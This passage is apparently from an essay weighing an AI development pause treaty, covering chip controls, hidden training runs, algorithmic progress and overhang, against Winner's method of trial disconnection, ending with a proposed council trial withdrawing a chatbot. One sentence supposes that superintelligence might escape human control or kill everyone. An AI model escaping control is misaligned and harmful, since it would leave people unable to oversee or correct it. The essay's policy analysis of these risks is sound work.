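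Winner complains that the most hopeful writers on technology put their trust in systems nobody has built yet, and so avoid the problems people already have. Supporters of a pause are fearful rather than hopeful, but they too concentrate on future systems. Nordmann argues more broadly that people debate whether to ban emerging technologies while taking cars and power plants for granted.

Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that Winner's method assumes people can use a technology, switch it off and still be able to learn from the result. If superintelligence might escape human control or kill everyone, nobody could safely study it this way. For the risks that the treaty addresses, stopping first makes more sense. But a pause on new models would not help a law firm that rewards prompts or a school whose pupils have stopped learning to write.

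### Objections to a pause

The usual objection to a pause is that someone will defect, because a developer or country that carries on alone could gain a large advantage. The 2023 letter had only a weak answer, since it asked companies to stop and governments to step in if they did not. MIRI's proposal relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. If the countries that host those companies joined the treaty, a defector would struggle to get enough new chips. It could still use the chips it had, so inspectors would need to know where those were.

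Hiding a large training run is difficult because of the chips and electricity it needs. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is meant to deal with small runs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 16 of them work at 40% of that speed, reaching the treaty's limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = about 160 million seconds

or five years. A cheat with a few unregistered chips would therefore not get far, though one with many small hidden clusters might.

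Better methods are harder to control than chips because inspectors cannot count them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a legal training run could achieve what had once taken 64 times as much computing power. MIRI therefore wants to ban some research as well. Progress in methods would probably slow under the treaty, since researchers test many of their ideas in large training runs. MIRI accepts that new methods could weaken the treaty, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

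A pause might also lead to a rush when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. After a six-month pause it would have doubled, and a developer could go straight to a model twice as large without learning from the sizes in between. This problem is serious for a short pause with a known end date, because companies have good reason to keep buying chips. It matters less for an open-ended ban, since few investors would pay for chips that companies might never be allowed to use. Even a six-month pause would give developers time to improve their safety methods, if they used it for that.

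### Objections to Winner's method

Disconnecting a technology can hurt people who depend on it, and they may not be the people who agreed to the trial. Australian children did not vote for the ban on social media for under-16s, and CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that one teenager is a witness in a High Court challenge to it. Winner's rules about safety and advance agreement partly address this problem. They work well for a class of students, but a hospital can't ask every future patient for their agreement. It would also have to exclude from the trial any use of AI where a delay could injure someone, and those may be the uses it most needs to understand.

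Short trials can also mislead. A school that tried the pouches for only one year would have concluded that they made pupils unhappier. Louise Holly of the University of Geneva told Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that it was unrealistic to expect Australian teenagers to radically change their habits in three months. Winner could say that early unhappiness is the withdrawal he wants people to record, but a group that decides whether to reconnect while its members are still miserable will probably reconnect. Four weeks was long enough for people to reconsider Facebook, but a school or office may need years, because it has to find new routines as well as break old habits.

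### A trial with AI

Pedersen and colleagues came close to such a trial when they took the AI colonoscopy program away from doctors at three Norwegian clinics, but they were mainly interested in how many growths the doctors found. Winner would also want to know how the work had changed.

Suppose a city council has 40 teams that use a chatbot to write letters and reports. It could choose 20 by lot to give up the chatbot for a year, while the others keep it, and then swap them. Staff would have to agree beforehand, and could keep AI for urgent cases or where a disabled colleague needed it. Before the trial, each team would write down what it used the chatbot for and what counted as doing its job well. The council would then record:

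- how long residents wait, and how many decisions turn out to be wrong
- which reports staff stop writing, and whether anyone asks for them
- what staff use instead, including overtime, colleagues' help and chatbots on their own phones
- what they miss, in a short weekly diary
- how well they write and check a report without AI, before the trial and after it
- how much of its budget each team would give up to get the chatbot back, at the start and at the end.

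The council might learn the most from the abandoned reports. If nobody missed them, the team may have been producing them only because the chatbot made them easy to write. If managers had also begun to judge the team by the number of reports, the council would have found a case of reverse adaptation. The records of what staff used instead would show whether they had really disconnected, and Australia's experience suggests that this is worth checking.

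Suppliers replace AI models quickly, so the council's chatbot would probably run on a different model before the year-long trial ended. The trial's findings might then apply to a chatbot the council could no longer buy. A pause on new models would make such a trial more useful, because the teams could decide whether to take back the same chatbot they had given up.
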